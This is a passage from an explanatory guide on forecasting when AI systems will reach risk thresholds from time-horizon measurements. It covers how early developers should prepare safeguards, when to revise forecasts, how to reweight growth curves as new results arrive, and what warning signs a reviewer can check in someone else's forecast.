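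If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the developer should plan by the 10% date. If it is 99 times as bad, which is plausible for a catastrophe, the developer should plan by the 1% date. Few forecasts give a reliable 1% date, so such a developer should start at once if it can.

Waiting until a threshold is close may not leave enough time for safeguards that take a year. Anthropic's August risk report put the company below its research threshold, but only about three months later the company said in a filing quoted by Cotra that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

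A developer can prepare for the early dates without assuming they are right. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. For example, a developer could build monitoring now but avoid emergency measures that its staff could keep up for only a year.

### When to revise

The forecaster should write down in advance which observations will change which input. A new task suite is reason to redo the calculation even if no new model has come out. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell when it changed suites in January 2026, and over the middle case's 6.2 doublings that drop moves the date seven months earlier. Timed human attempts at week-long tasks would also justify revising the starting horizon and possibly the slope.

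The best series for tracking the real-work gap is OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, which was 46% in October 2026. If the slope of the curve stays the same, the rate in April 2027 should be about 64% if real-work horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 52% if they double every 12 months. A result near 52% would support Naam's view that the gap is widening, provided researchers were still giving agents similar tasks.

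One new model with a horizon twice or half the predicted length should barely change the forecast, since METR says the choice of tasks alone often produces errors of that size. Several such models in a row on the same side of the trend line are better evidence for revising it. The three curves in the example also take time to separate. At the end of June 2027, they imply 50% horizons of roughly 140 hours with the slowdown, 250 with steady growth and 300 with accelerating growth. By the end of that year, they imply 260, 790 and 1,600 hours.

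The forecaster can then give more weight to the curves that predicted the result better. Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of 260 hours at the end of 2027, with a standard error of one doubling. The weight on the slowdown rises from 25% to 63%, while the weight on steady growth falls from 50% to 35% and the weight on accelerating growth falls from 25% to 2%. Lifland and colleagues used a cruder version of this method in November by keeping only the simulated paths that matched METR's estimate. If hardly any paths match, as they found, the forecaster should also suspect that the forecasting model is wrong.

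### Checking someone else's forecast

A reviewer can catch many bad forecasts by redoing the sum. If the forecast doesn't give enough information for that, it isn't ready to use. Other warning signs are:

- The range covers only sampling error. Someone quoting the dates of Malo and colleagues, for example, could easily drop the caveat that came with them.
- The task length has no argument behind it, or it grew after agents passed the previous one.
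- The hazard is in a specialist's hours while the horizon is in a newcomer's, or the forecaster uses newcomers' hours and still applies the full 33-fold gap.
- The current doubling time already includes the effect of AI assistance, and the forecaster adds the same effect again as acceleration.
- Dividing the starting horizon by ten hardly changes the date. The assumed curve is then producing the answer, and the measurements contribute little.
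- Every input is at the cautious end of its range, or every one is at the alarming end.
- Earlier versions have disappeared, so nobody can see how the dates moved or why.

A reviewer can also run the method on old data and compare the dates it predicts with what happened. This works for time horizons, where the data go back to 2019. It works less well for the effect of AI on research, because AI automated very little research before 2025, according to METR's note on its simpler model.
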